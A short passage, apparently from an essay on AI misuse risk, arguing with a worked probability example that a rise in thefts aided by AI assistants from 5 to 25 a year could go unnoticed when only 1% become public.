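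A rise in successful thefts could be hard to notice. Suppose there are 5 a year and only 1% become public. If assistants spread and the number rises to 25, the chance of another year without a confirmed case falls only from 95% to 78%.
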